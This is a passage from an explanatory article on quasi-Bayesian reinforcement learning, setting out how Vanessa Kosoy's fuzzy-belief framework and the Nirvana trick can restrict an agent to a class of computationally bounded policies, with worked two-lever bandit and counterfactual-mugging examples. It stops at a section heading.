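# Limiting an agent's computation by restricting its policy class in quasi-Bayesian reinforcement learning

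## Policies, priors and limits on computation

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to act well in an environment it does not understand. Much of its theory concerns ideal agents, which always take the best action given what they have seen, however long that action takes to compute. No machine can do this outside very small problems. One remedy is to consider only a chosen class of policies, or rules for choosing actions, and look for the best policy in that class. The class might contain, for example, the policies a computer could carry out within a fixed time per step. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, built such a restriction into quasi-Bayesian reinforcement learning, an early form of infra-Bayesianism. In that theory, a hypothesis may describe only part of the world, or hold only to a degree. Other theorists have capped the length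 and running time of programs, given the agent a prior over its own policies, penalized it for departing from a reference policy, or limited its memory. All these proposals use the same few definitions, which a gambling problem with two levers can illustrate.

### Two levers

An agent faces two levers, left and right. Each pull pays one coin or nothing. One lever pays with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, and the agent knows these odds but not which lever has which. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces the name "two-armed bandit" to a 1956 paper on this problem. The more general problem, in which the odds are also unknown, goes back to the biostatistician William Thompson in 1933, who had medical treatments in mind.

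At each step the agent takes an action (here, a pull of the left or the right lever) and receives an observation (a coin or no coin), which in this example is also the reward. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. Since each step can go four ways, there are $4^t$ possible histories after $t$ pulls.

An environment is a function that takes a history and the next action and returns a probability for each observation. The example has two candidate environments, $\nu_L$, where the left lever is the good one, and $\nu_R$, where the right lever is. In both, the probabilities don't depend on the history, which makes bandits unusually simple. In general, they can depend on everything that has happened. For example, a lever might pay only if the agent did not pull it last time.

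A policy is the matching function on the agent's side, which takes a history and returns an action or a probability for each action. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write it as $\pi : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta\mathcal{A}$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all histories and $\Delta\mathcal{A}$ is the set of probability distributions over actions. Learning does not change a policy in this sense, although in looser everyday usage "pull left" might be called the policy and learning would change it. Suppose an agent keeps a count $d$, starting at zero. It adds one whenever the left lever gives a reward or the right lever fails to, and subtracts one whenever the left lever fails to give a reward or the right lever gives one. It pulls left if $d$ is zero or more, and right otherwise. The agent may switch levers many times as evidence comes in, but it has one policy throughout,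 because the function already specifies when to switch. Forbidding a policy therefore rules out a way of learning as well as a way of acting.

The definition also makes the space of policies enormous. Over three pulls, the agent might have to act at any of 21 histories, so there are $2^{21}$ (about two million) policies that never randomise. Over ten pulls, the number of such policies has more than 100,000 digits.

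### Value and regret

To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole future. The usual choice is discounted utility,

$$U = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, between 0 and 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front scales the total so that it too lies between 0 and 1. A $\gamma$ close to 1 means a patient agent. At $\gamma = 0.99$, on the measure of effective horizon that Kim and Lee use, all but a hundredth of the weight falls on the first 459 pulls. When theorists let the agent's horizon grow, they let $\gamma$ approach 1.

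The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, written $V_\nu^\pi$, is the utility it earns there on average. Its regret is the shortfall against the best policy for that environment:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_\nu(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_\nu^{\pi'} - V_\nu^{\pi} .$$

In either version of the two-lever problem the best policy pulls the good lever every time and earns 0.8. Direct calculation gives these regrets at $\gamma = 0.99$, with every policy except the coin toss starting on the left:

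| Policy | What it must remember | Regret if left is good | Regret if right is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull left | nothing | 0 | 0.6 |
| Toss a fair coin each time | nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Stay after a coin, switch after a failure | the last pull | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| The count rule | the number $d$ | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The count rule does well because, whichever lever the agent pulls, $d$ moves in the right direction with probability 0.8. It soon drifts away from zero and seldom comes back. The expected number of bad pulls over an endless future is about 0.56 if the left lever is good and 2.2 if the right one is, and each bad pull costs 0.6 of a coin on average. Much of the bandit literature adds up such losses without discounting; *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026), for example, works with cumulative regret over a fixed number of rounds. By that reckoning the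 count rule never loses more than four thirds of a coin in expectation. Discounted regret spreads the same loss over an ever longer horizon, so it falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and it does so in both environments. A set of environments for which some policy achieves this is learnable. (The definition lets the policy vary with $\gamma$, though here one rule serves for all.)

This example is easier than most. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) finds that, in the symmetric two-lever problem, the greedy policy of always pulling the lever that currently looks better is optimal. Pulling one lever is equally informative about the other, so exploring for its own sake gains nothing. If one lever is a fair coin, the symmetry breaks and cumulative regret grows logarithmically with the horizon, so the average loss per pull still tends to zero.

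All of these results assume that the true environment is $\nu_L$ or $\nu_R$. A setting is realizable if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. If somebody swaps the levers every evening, the two-lever problem is no longer realizable for this agent, and its small regret on $\nu_L$ and $\nu_R$ does not guarantee that it will do well. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the assumption is weak if the set of hypotheses is large enough, as the set of all computable environments is. This argument does not help an agent with limited computing power. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of the research programme that includes infra-Bayesianism, points out that such an agent can usually work only with hypotheses that take little computation to simulate, and the true environment may not be one of them.

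### Mixtures, the universal prior and AIXI

An agent that does not know its environment can assign each candidate $\nu$ a prior weight $w(\nu)$ and average their predictions. The result is itself an environment, the Bayesian mixture:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) .$$

Here $e_{1:t}$ denotes the first $t$ observations with their rewards, and $a_{1:t}$ the corresponding actions. With equal weights on $\nu_L$ and $\nu_R$, the mixture predicts a coin with probability 0.5 from either lever. If the left lever then pays, the odds that it is the good one rise to four to one, and the mixture's probability that it pays again rises to 0.68. In general, the odds in favour of $\nu_L$ are $4^d$. The posterior therefore depends on the history only through the count $d$, and the count rule is the optimal policy for the mixture.

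The next question is which environments to include and how to weight them. The most ambitious answer, descended from Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, is to include every environment that a program can generate and to favour short programs. This is the universal prior:

$$w(\nu) \propto 2^{-K(\nu)} ,$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$. Each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that acts optimally in the resulting mixture:

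$$\pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V_\xi^{\pi} .$$

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls AIXI "optimal" in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over environments with these weights. Other agents can still earn more in some environments.

AIXI is incomputable. No algorithm can compute $K(\nu)$ in general, the mixture has infinitely many terms, and the maximum ranges over every policy. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that no program is guaranteed to settle on AIXI's choices, even if it can revise its answers forever.

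Restricting the agent's hypotheses to environments that a computer can simulate quickly reduces the computation needed for prediction, but the agent must still plan, which means comparing futures that branch with every action and every observation. In the two-lever example, a plan that looks 20 pulls ahead and treats every history separately has more than a trillion endpoints.

Exact planning is sometimes feasible in bandit problems because many histories are equivalent. If the levers' success probabilities are unknown and independent, the agent only needs to track how often each lever has succeeded and failed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, puts the number of such tallies at the order of $h^{2n}$ for $n$ levers and $h$ pulls and calls exact planning intractable. In practice, feasibility depends on $n$. Two levers and 100 pulls give about 4.6 million tallies, which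 a laptop can handle, and Jacko argues that much larger two-lever problems can be solved exactly than the literature commonly assumes. Ten levers give about $3 \times 10^{22}$. An agent that discounts rewards over an infinite horizon can instead use the Gittins index, a single number computed for each lever independently of the others. The index does not extend to bandits whose success probabilities depend on an observed signal that changes from step to step, a problem the survey describes as provably intractable.

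Most environments have no such shortcuts. Leike and Hutter collect the standard results. An agent that sees the full state of its environment and knows how the environment behaves can plan in time polynomial in the number of states. When part of the state is hidden, deciding whether some policy beats a given score is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Uncertainty about which environment the agent is in also makes planning hard. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, if mistakes can be irreversible, even approximating the best policy for a mixture of a few deterministic hypotheses is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected. Limiting the computation inside each hypothesis typically gives an agent that is computable but still impractically slow.

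### A policy is not a program

A policy is a function, so it has no running time. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes the agent function, which specifies what the agent does in response to everything it might perceive, from the agent program, which produces this behaviour on a particular machine. Many programs can produce the same behaviour. One program for the count rule stores $d$ and adjusts it by one after each pull. Another recomputes $d$ from the full history every time, so it slows down as the history grows. A third builds the tree of possible futures before each pull and picks the best branch, breaking ties to the left. All three pull the same levers, but the third would take longer than a human lifetime to finish its first long plan.

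Running a policy takes computation, even after the policy has been chosen. A policy is "computable within a budget" if at least one program can carry it out within that budget. Russell and Subramanian add that the answer must come on time. A chess program that always finds the best move but loses because it runs out of time does not play optimal chess. A given machine can compute far fewer functions on time than it could compute eventually.

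Selecting a good policy can take vast computation even when running it takes very little. Leike and Hutter give an extreme case. If the agent's lifetime is fixed at $m$ steps, only finitely many policies differ within that lifetime, so AIXI's policy could be written as a finite table. It is therefore computable by a program that looks up each action in the table, but nobody has a method for filling in the table. Similarly, in chess, some program that fits in eight megabytes of memory must do at least as well as every other such program under tournament conditions, but Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they cannot yet identify it.

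### What an exclusion might limit

If a theorist rules out every policy that takes too much computation to run, what computation does this limit, and what does the agent lose?

In the two-lever example, if the budget leaves no room for memory, every permitted policy pulls left with a probability that does not depend on earlier results. The regrets in $\nu_L$ and $\nu_R$ then always add up to 0.6, so at least one of them is 0.3 or more, however patient the agent is. An agent that can remember the last pull can reduce the larger regret to about 0.12, but no further, however long it plays. With an unbounded counter, the larger regret goes to zero. This pair of environments is therefore learnable in the ordinary sense but not within a small enough policy class, unless regret is measured against the best permitted policy.

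Restricting an agent to policies that take limited computation to run bounds the computation needed to run whichever policy is chosen. It does not by itself limit the computation needed to choose one, and could even increase it, because in some restricted classes the best policy may be harder to find than the best policy overall. It also leaves open whether the agent makes this choice while it acts or its designer makes it beforehand.

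Theories also differ in where they put the exclusion. It often appears in the mathematics as a probability of zero, and the effect of that zero depends on where it appears.

A zero in the prior over environments rules out an environment. If $w(\nu_R) = 0$, the weight on $\nu_R$ stays at zero however often the left lever fails, because Bayes' rule updates a weight by multiplying it. The agent therefore pulls left forever, with a regret of 0.6 if the right lever is the good one. More generally, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* notes that a policy can be optimal for a prior and do arbitrarily badly in an environment to which that prior gives no weight. The zero does not exclude any policy, however, so the agent could still use the count rule but expects no advantage from it.

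Some agents keep a prior over policies instead, or as well. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions rather than searching through all future action sequences. It predicts them with a mixture of candidate policies, which it reweights by how well each has predicted its actions so far. If the count rule has weight zero in that mixture, the agent will never use it to predict its own actions. This affects what the agent does only through the values it computes from its predictions.

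The theorist can also choose a reference policy $\rho$ and penalize the agent for departing from it, usually in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If $\rho$ pulls the right lever one time in a thousand, an agent that pulls right for certain receives a penalty of about 6.9 units for that step, and it may still pull right if it expects enough benefit. If $\rho$ never pulls right, the penalty for doing so with any positive probability is infinite, which rules out the action whatever the agent believes about the levers.

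A prior over environments can also constrain an agent's behaviour without giving any hypothesis zero weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an example from Leike and Hutter, the dogmatic prior, which gives heavy weight to an environment that stops all reward for good once the agent departs from some arbitrary policy. With the two levers, suppose the agent has two hypotheses. One is $\nu_R$. Under the other, the left lever still pays with probability 0.2, but the first pull of the right lever pays nothing and ends all payment for good. As long as the agent pulls left, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift their weights. Pulling left for ever is worth 0.2, while switching to the right is worth 0.8 times the weight on $\nu_R$. An agent that gives the punishing hypothesis more than three quarters of its prior will therefore never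 pull the right lever, even when $\nu_R$ is true and has positive prior weight.

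## How quasi-Bayesian reinforcement learning excludes policies

Kosoy excludes a policy by assuming the worst about any world in which the agent follows it. The policy remains among the agent's options but gets the lowest possible score, rather than a probability of zero. This works because quasi-Bayesian reinforcement learning defines hypotheses and scores policies against them in unusual ways.

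### Incomplete hypotheses

Suppose again that somebody keeps swapping the two levers, and that predicting the swaps would take more computation than the agent has. Kosoy proposes letting the agent form a hypothesis about the levers that leaves the swapper out. For example, the hypothesis might be that at every pull one lever pays with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, and that which is which may change at any time for any reason. Many environments fit this description, and the set of them is an incomplete hypothesis. Such a set has to be convex, which means that if two environments belong to it, so does any environment that picks between them at random at the start.

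The agent has no probabilities for the members of the set, so it cannot average over them. (Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.) It uses the maximin rule instead, and chooses the policy whose worst case is best:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu \in \Phi} V_\mu^\pi ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the set. Kosoy describes this as a game against an imaginary opponent called Murphy, after Murphy's law, who knows the agent's policy and picks the worst environment that the hypothesis allows.

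If the agent tosses a fair coin before each pull, it earns 0.5 on average whatever the swapper does. No policy can guarantee more, because Murphy can choose the environment in which the good lever is picked at random each time. Murphy can hold any policy that never randomises to 0.2 by working out which lever it will pull next and giving that lever the bad odds. This includes the count rule, which did so well when the levers stayed put.

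Maximin can also protect an agent from bets that only look fair. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, gives an example with two players, Bob and Ingrid. A powerful predictor, Omega, chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask, and a player may bet on the answer. Each question is equally likely to have either answer. A right answer wins \$1.10 and a wrong one loses \$1. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his answers have no influence on the truth, so he expects to gain five cents a round and bets. But Omega can predict his answers, and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only when he would be right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Ingrid's hypothesis is the set of all the ways Omega might choose. For any bets she considers, some member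 of the set makes them lose on average, so she declines.

A maximin agent assumes the worst only about what its hypothesis leaves open. If the hypothesis is true and the agent has learned it, the agent earns at least the maximin value in the long run, and more if the environment is better than the worst case.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) proves that an agent can learn an incomplete hypothesis from data when it only makes predictions and takes no actions. The paper's simplest example is a sequence of bits in which every second bit copies the one before it, while the others follow no pattern the forecaster can find. A forecaster should learn to expect the copying even if it never learns to predict the others. The theorem says that for any countable list of incomplete hypotheses, there is a single forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every true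 hypothesis on the list. Several can be true at once, since a sequence can have more than one regularity.

The proof uses an imaginary betting market in which the forecast sets the prices and each hypothesis has gamblers whose bets are profitable if it is true. The forecaster chooses prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, so each gambler's winnings are bounded. This bound prevents the forecast from repeatedly violating a true hypothesis, because that hypothesis's gamblers would then win without limit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, but Kosoy explicitly leaves aside how much computation finding them would take.

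Kosoy gave an example, for agents that act, in which incomplete hypotheses look much easier to learn than arbitrary payoffs. A bandit has a lever for every number between 0 and 1, and each lever's payoff never changes. If the payoffs follow a polynomial of degree at most $d$, the agent can pull $d+1$ levers, work out the polynomial and go to its peak. If the payoffs can follow any pattern, the agent can't use past results to predict an untried lever's payoff, and it may never find the best lever. In Kosoy's intermediate case, each hypothesis is that the payoffs are nowhere below a given polynomial. The agent repeatedly finds the most optimistic polynomial that fits its results so far and pulls the lever at its peak. It only has to do as well as the highest peak of any true lower bound. Kosoy expected fast convergence when $d$ is small, though she had not derived a rate.

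### From minimax regret to maximin

Before adopting maximin, Kosoy proposed in her first essay on incomplete models that an agent choose the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest. This rule, called minimax regret, comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, so she named the agents "Bayes-Savage" agents. She was trying to solve the grain-of-truth problem, in which agents of equal power cannot include one another among their hypotheses.

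She also argued against maximin, using the example of a bandit about which the agent knows only that each lever's odds never change. In the worst case no lever ever pays, so all policies are equally good and maximin gives the agent no reason to prefer a lever that has been paying well. Minimax regret does give it a reason, because ignoring a lever causes large regret in the environments where that lever is good.

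By 2019, in short comments online, Kosoy was using maximin after all. This version avoids the earlier problem by giving the agent many narrower hypotheses and applying maximin to each one. One hypothesis might be that the left lever pays at least 80% of the time, and another that the right lever pays at least 30% of the time. An agent that learns both must earn at least 0.8 in the long run whenever the first is true. It can no longer ignore a good lever because some other hypothesis allows every lever to be bad.

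Kosoy called the result quasi-Bayesian reinforcement learning, but statisticians were already using the term "quasi-Bayesian". In *Quasi-Bayesian behaviour*, Girón and Ríos (1980) dropped the Bayesian assumption that a decision maker can compare every pair of acts. They found that the resulting theory was still coherent and included ordinary Bayesian theory as a special case. In *An Informal Introduction to Quasi-Bayesian Theory*, Cozman (1997) presents it as a theory of sets of probability distributions and adds that the original theory had no clear statement of how to make decisions.

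The two theories therefore share a central idea, but there is no clear evidence that Kosoy took the name from Girón and Ríos. Her first essay starts from a problem about interacting agents and uses Savage's decision rule. The theories also treat hard comparisons differently. If the agent knows only that one of the two levers is good, "always pull left" is better in one environment and "always pull right" is better in the other. Without comparability, a decision maker can leave the two policies unranked. Under maximin, every policy has a score, here 0.2 for both, so any two policies are either ranked or tied.

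### Fuzzy beliefs

An incomplete hypothesis either contains an environment or doesn't. Kosoy generalised this to a fuzzy belief, which gives each environment $\mu$ a degree of membership $\varphi(\mu)$ between 0 and 1. The function $\varphi$ must be concave, so a random choice between two environments has at least the average of their memberships. Its highest value must be 1. The value of a policy under a fuzzy belief is

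$$V^{\pi}(\varphi) = 1 + \inf_{\mu}\left( \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U] - \varphi(\mu) \right) ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U]$ is the average utility of $\pi$ in $\mu$, written $V_\mu^\pi$ above, and the infimum (in effect, the minimum) ranges over all environments whatsoever.

One way to read the formula is that Murphy may now pick any environment $\mu$ but must give the agent $1 - \varphi(\mu)$ points for doing so. This amount is zero for environments with full membership and rises to one full point, as much as the agent could earn, for environments with no membership.

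Suppose $\varphi$ marks an ordinary set. Inside the set the fee is zero and the agent scores its utility. Outside it, with membership 0, the agent scores at least 1, because the fee alone is 1 and utility is never negative. Murphy gains nothing by leaving the set, so the value is the worst case over the set, as before. (Concavity forces some environments just outside the set to have intermediate membership. These are random choices between members and non-members, and the fee still makes them no better for Murphy than the members they contain.)

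A belief can give an environment partial membership, and the degree of membership affects how much a policy is worth. Suppose $\varphi$ gives full membership to $\nu_L$, where the left lever is good, and 0.4 to $\nu_R$, where the right lever is good. The policy "always pull left" earns 0.8 in $\nu_L$. In $\nu_R$ it earns 0.2, and one minus the membership adds 0.6, which again makes 0.8, so $\nu_R$ does not lower the policy's value. If the membership of $\nu_R$ rises to 0.7, the added amount falls to 0.3 and always pulling left is worth only 0.5. The count rule then does far better, at about 0.797 for a discount factor of 0.99.

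Kosoy's main argument for fuzzy beliefs is that they can express almost any demand one might make of a learning agent. Suppose a designer wants the agent's utility in each environment $\mu$ to reach at least $f(\mu)$ as its horizon grows:

$$\lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi_\gamma}[U] \ge f(\mu) .$$

The designer can use $f$ itself as the fuzzy belief. A policy's value is then 1 minus the largest amount by which it misses its target in any environment, so maximizing the value minimizes the largest shortfall. A policy that meets every target has value 1, and a policy with value 0.95 misses no target by more than 0.05.

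A policy that learns this belief achieves the targets if they are achievable in the long run, and otherwise gets as close as any policy could in the worst case. An ordinary set, for example, gives unachievable targets, since the target is a perfect utility of 1 in every member. The function $f$ does not have to start out concave. A policy's utility in a random choice between environments is the average of its utilities in each, so a policy that meets the original targets also meets the concave version.

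For a suitable target, this also covers Kosoy's earlier rule. If the target is the best achievable utility in $\mu$ minus some allowance, the agent's regret can be at most that allowance. The target can also be the utility of a fixed policy, in which case the agent has to do at least as well as that policy. In both cases the belief has to vary with the discount factor, which Kosoy considers harmless.

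The agent can hold many fuzzy beliefs, with a prior weight on each. Kosoy defines a belief that combines them, and substituting it into the value formula shows that a policy's score under the combined belief is the weighted average of its scores under the separate ones. The theory is Bayesian in that it averages over hypotheses, and it assumes the worst only within each one. As in ordinary Bayesian theory, if some policy can learn all the hypotheses in the prior, the best policy for the combined belief also learns them.

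### The Nirvana trick

So far, Murphy's fee for an environment has been the same for every policy. To exclude a policy, the fee must depend on which policy the agent follows. Kosoy gets this dependence from a device she originally developed for decision problems in which somebody predicts what the agent will do.

Her example is a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. In every round Omega tosses a coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks the agent to pay 0.1. If it lands the other way, Omega gives the agent a prize of 1, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid when asked. An agent that pays loses 0.1 and gets nothing back that round, but over many rounds it does much better than an agent that refuses.

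The difficulty is that the prize depends on what the agent would have done, while an environment can respond only to what the agent has actually done. Kosoy lets Murphy make the prediction instead. At the start of each round Murphy guesses whether the agent will pay if asked, and the prize depends on that guess. If the agent is then asked and proves the guess wrong, it gets a large bonus. Later work calls this bonus Nirvana. In Kosoy's example the bonus is 2, so an agent that pays after Murphy has guessed that it won't receives 1.9. These are the average rewards per round:

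| Agent's policy | If Murphy guesses "pays" | If Murphy guesses "refuses" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Refuse when asked | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

In each row Murphy does best by guessing correctly, so paying is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.1) = 0.45$ a round and refusing is worth 0. The maximin agent therefore pays. It never receives the bonus, which only needs to be large enough to deter Murphy from guessing wrong. In this example, any bonus of 1 or more is enough.

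One objection is that the trick changes the problem. In Newcomb's problem, the rules already specify what an agent receives if the predictor is wrong, and this doesn't include the huge bonus that the agent expects. Kosoy replied that the agent should be judged by what it does. In a repeated problem with an accurate predictor, an agent with this hypothesis learns to get the best reward available, whatever it believes about events that never happen. If the predictor did make a mistake, the bonus would not arrive and the agent would learn that its hypothesis was false. For a predictor that sometimes errs, she treats the prediction as a perfect guess with random noise added, and the agent expects the bonus only if its action contradicts the guess without the noise.

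The trick fails as it stands if the agent can randomise in a way Murphy cannot foresee. In the mugging example, an agent that pays three quarters of the time when asked would expect about 0.71 a round whichever guess Murphy makes. Much of that is bonuses for wrong guesses, which the agent will never receive from a real predictor. Kosoy sketched a repair in which the agent applies a statistical test to the predictor's record. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Kosoy wrote with the pseudonymous Diffractor, avoids the problem by allowing only deterministic policies. An agent that wants to randomise has to use a random number generator in its environment, where Murphy may be able to interfere with it.

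Murphy can also guess an entire policy instead of a single choice. A wrong guess brings Nirvana as soon as the agent does something the guessed policy would not have done. As long as any wrong guess would come to light in this way, Murphy guesses correctly, and the membership of each environment can depend on the guess. The belief then behaves as though it depended on the agent's own policy:

$$V^{\pi} = 1 + \inf_{\mu}\left( \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U] - f(\pi, \mu) \right) .$$

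A designer can now set targets that refer to the policy itself. Kosoy's example is requiring a policy to do at least as well as it would if someone altered it in a particular way.

### Setting the target to 1

In one of her 2019 comments, Kosoy says that the agent can be restricted to a class of policies by setting $f(\pi, \mu)$ to 1 for every policy outside the class. She mentions limits on computing resources as one possible restriction. She doesn't derive the rule there, but it follows directly from the value formula.

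Let $C$ be the class of permitted policies and $\varphi$ the belief that the agent would otherwise have. Define

$$f(\pi, \mu) = \begin{cases} \varphi(\mu) & \text{if } \pi \in C, \\ 1 & \text{if } \pi \notin C. \end{cases}$$

A permitted policy has the same value as before. For an excluded policy, the two 1s in the formula cancel:

$$V^{\pi} = 1 + \inf_{\mu}\left( \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U] - 1 \right) = \inf_{\mu} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U] .$$

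Every environment now has full membership, so Murphy can choose any of them without penalty. One of them never gives any reward, whatever the agent does, so the excluded policy scores 0, the lowest possible score. As long as some permitted policy scores more than 0, the agent will choose the best policy in $C$.

The designer excludes a policy by setting its target utility to 1 in every possible environment, including those where no utility is available. The policy falls short by 1 in those environments, and its score is 1 minus that shortfall, which is 0.

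Take a bandit with two options at each step. A safe arm always pays 0.6. The other option is to answer a puzzle, which pays 1 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A new puzzle appears at every step. Solving one takes more time than the agent's budget allows, the answers are too long to guess with any real chance of success, and there are too many possible puzzles for an affordable program to store the answers. To keep the example simple, suppose the agent knows all this, so that its belief marks this one environment. The scores are as follows:

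| Policy | Permitted? | Value without the exclusion | Regret without it | Value with the exclusion | Regret with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve every puzzle | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always pull the safe arm | yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Guess every answer | yes | about 0 | about 1 | about 0 | about 0.6 |

Without the exclusion, the best policy is one the agent cannot run in time. Every policy it can run in time has a regret of about 0.4 or more, and greater patience does not remove this shortfall, because the safe arm falls 0.4 short at every step. None of these policies can learn the hypothesis, even though it describes the world perfectly. With the exclusion, the solver scores 0 and the safe arm is optimal at 0.6. The safe arm gets the same reward as before, but its regret falls to zero because it is now compared with the best permitted policy instead of the best policy overall.

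Murphy's guess about the agent determines which environments Murphy can choose. Suppose the agent is going to pull the safe arm. If Murphy guesses that the agent is a solver, Murphy can choose any environment, including the one that gives no reward. But the agent contradicts this guess as soon as it pulls the safe arm instead of answering the first puzzle, and it collects the bonus. Murphy therefore has to guess correctly, which leaves only the environment in which the safe arm gives a reward of 0.6. If the agent really is a solver, the correct guess lets Murphy choose any environment.

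The designer has given the solver a score of 0 to stop the agent from choosing that policy. The score contains no information about puzzles and does not predict what the solver would earn. A machine fast enough to run the solver in this environment would earn 1 at every step.

This construction excludes a policy by setting a number to 1, so it differs from a prior weight of zero. The two are easy to confuse because both exclude something by setting a number between 0 and 1 to one of its extremes. A membership of 0 in a fuzzy belief also effectively removes an environment, because Murphy no longer has any reason to choose it. A reader might therefore expect a 0 to remove a policy as well.

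Using 0 would have the opposite effect. If $f(\pi, \mu)$ were 0 for every environment, any choice by Murphy would incur a penalty of a full point, and the policy would score at least 1. No permitted policy can score higher than 1, so the agent would have no reason to avoid the policies its designer wanted to forbid. Such a belief would also break Kosoy's requirement that the highest membership be 1. To exclude a policy, the designer has to treat every environment as entirely possible when the agent follows it. This makes the agent's belief as uninformative as possible, unlike a zero prior weight, which means the agent is certain something is false.

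The exclusion lowers the scores of certain policies and keeps every hypothesis, unlike a zero prior weight, which rules out a hypothesis and leaves every policy available. Because the theory averages these scores over hypotheses, the designer has to build the exclusion into every hypothesis. If only one hypothesis contains it, an excluded policy loses only the score it would have had under that hypothesis, and it may still have the highest average.

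### Infra-Bayesianism and the limits of generality

Quasi-Bayesian reinforcement learning lasted about a year under that name. *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of writing on its successor, dates the first post to 26 August 2020. In that post, Diffractor and Vanessa wrote that the new theory superseded all the earlier posts on incomplete models. They had set out to summarise those posts but found that the mathematics did not quite work.

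One problem was how to update on evidence. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which an agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then calls heads or tails. In the first environment, the agent gets 1 if its call matches the coin and nothing otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it calls. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for calling tails and nothing for calling heads. Before the toss, the best plan is to call tails every time. This earns 0.5 on average in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. Calling whatever the coin shows earns 1 in the first but only 0.25 in the second.

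Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this the same probability, so the agent keeps both. Calling heads now gives a utility of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and calling tails gives the reverse. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. To stay consistent, it has to remember how much of its expected utility came from the branch where the coin landed tails, which was 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Adding these amounts back restores the original comparison. Hypotheses in infra-Bayesianism therefore include this extra information, which a plain set of environments lacks.

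*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* presents a later version of the theory that still uses fuzzy beliefs. It builds them from functions that resemble probability distributions but may add up to less than 1. A distribution's degree of membership is the largest factor by which one can multiply it and stay within the hypothesis. The missing probability represents a logical contradiction, which an agent causes by doing something its predicted policy would not have done. This replaces the bonus. The theory works with losses, and a contradiction adds none, so an opponent trying to maximize the agent's loss avoids guessing the agent's policy incorrectly.

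The same work treats counterfactual mugging with a payment of \$100 and a prize of \$10,000. It scales losses so that winning the prize is 0, receiving nothing is about 0.99, and paying is 1. An agent that pays has an expected loss of 0.5 if the mugger correctly guesses that it would pay. If the guess is wrong, the half of the probability in which the mugger asks for money disappears, leaving a loss of about 0.495, so the worst case is 0.5. An agent that refuses has a worst case of about 0.99, so the theory recommends paying. According to *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, both causal and evidential decision theory, the two standard accounts of rational choice, recommend refusing.

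Diffractor later remarked that the Nirvana trick had gone from a strange hack that happened to work to a natural consequence of the mathematics once it was tidied. Kosoy's exclusion carries over just as directly. If an excluded policy is consistent with every possible distribution over outcomes, its expected loss is 1, the worst possible.

Kosoy herself pointed out that the more general a framework is, the less we learn from it about what an agent should be like. The exclusion of policies is an example. The derivation doesn't involve computation, and with a different $C$ the same formula would exclude every policy that ever pulls the left lever. Any connection with a time budget has to come from the designer's choice of $C$.

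She nevertheless considered the framework the right starting point, because it provides a language for stating what an agent should achieve. In her view, the substantial work is to prove which sets of fuzzy hypotheses an agent can learn, and how much data and computation it needs to learn them. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) address the first part of this problem for models that assign a convex set of outcome distributions to each decision. An adversary may choose from the set at every step, based on the whole history. Their results bound the reward an agent loses while learning, not the computation it needs to choose its decisions.

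## What the quasi-Bayesian exclusion does and does not limit

Suppose a designer lets $C$ be the set of policies that a computer can carry out within a fixed time per step, and excludes every other policy by Kosoy's rule. Most of the consequences follow from her definitions, but she has not stated them herself.

### Behaviour and programs

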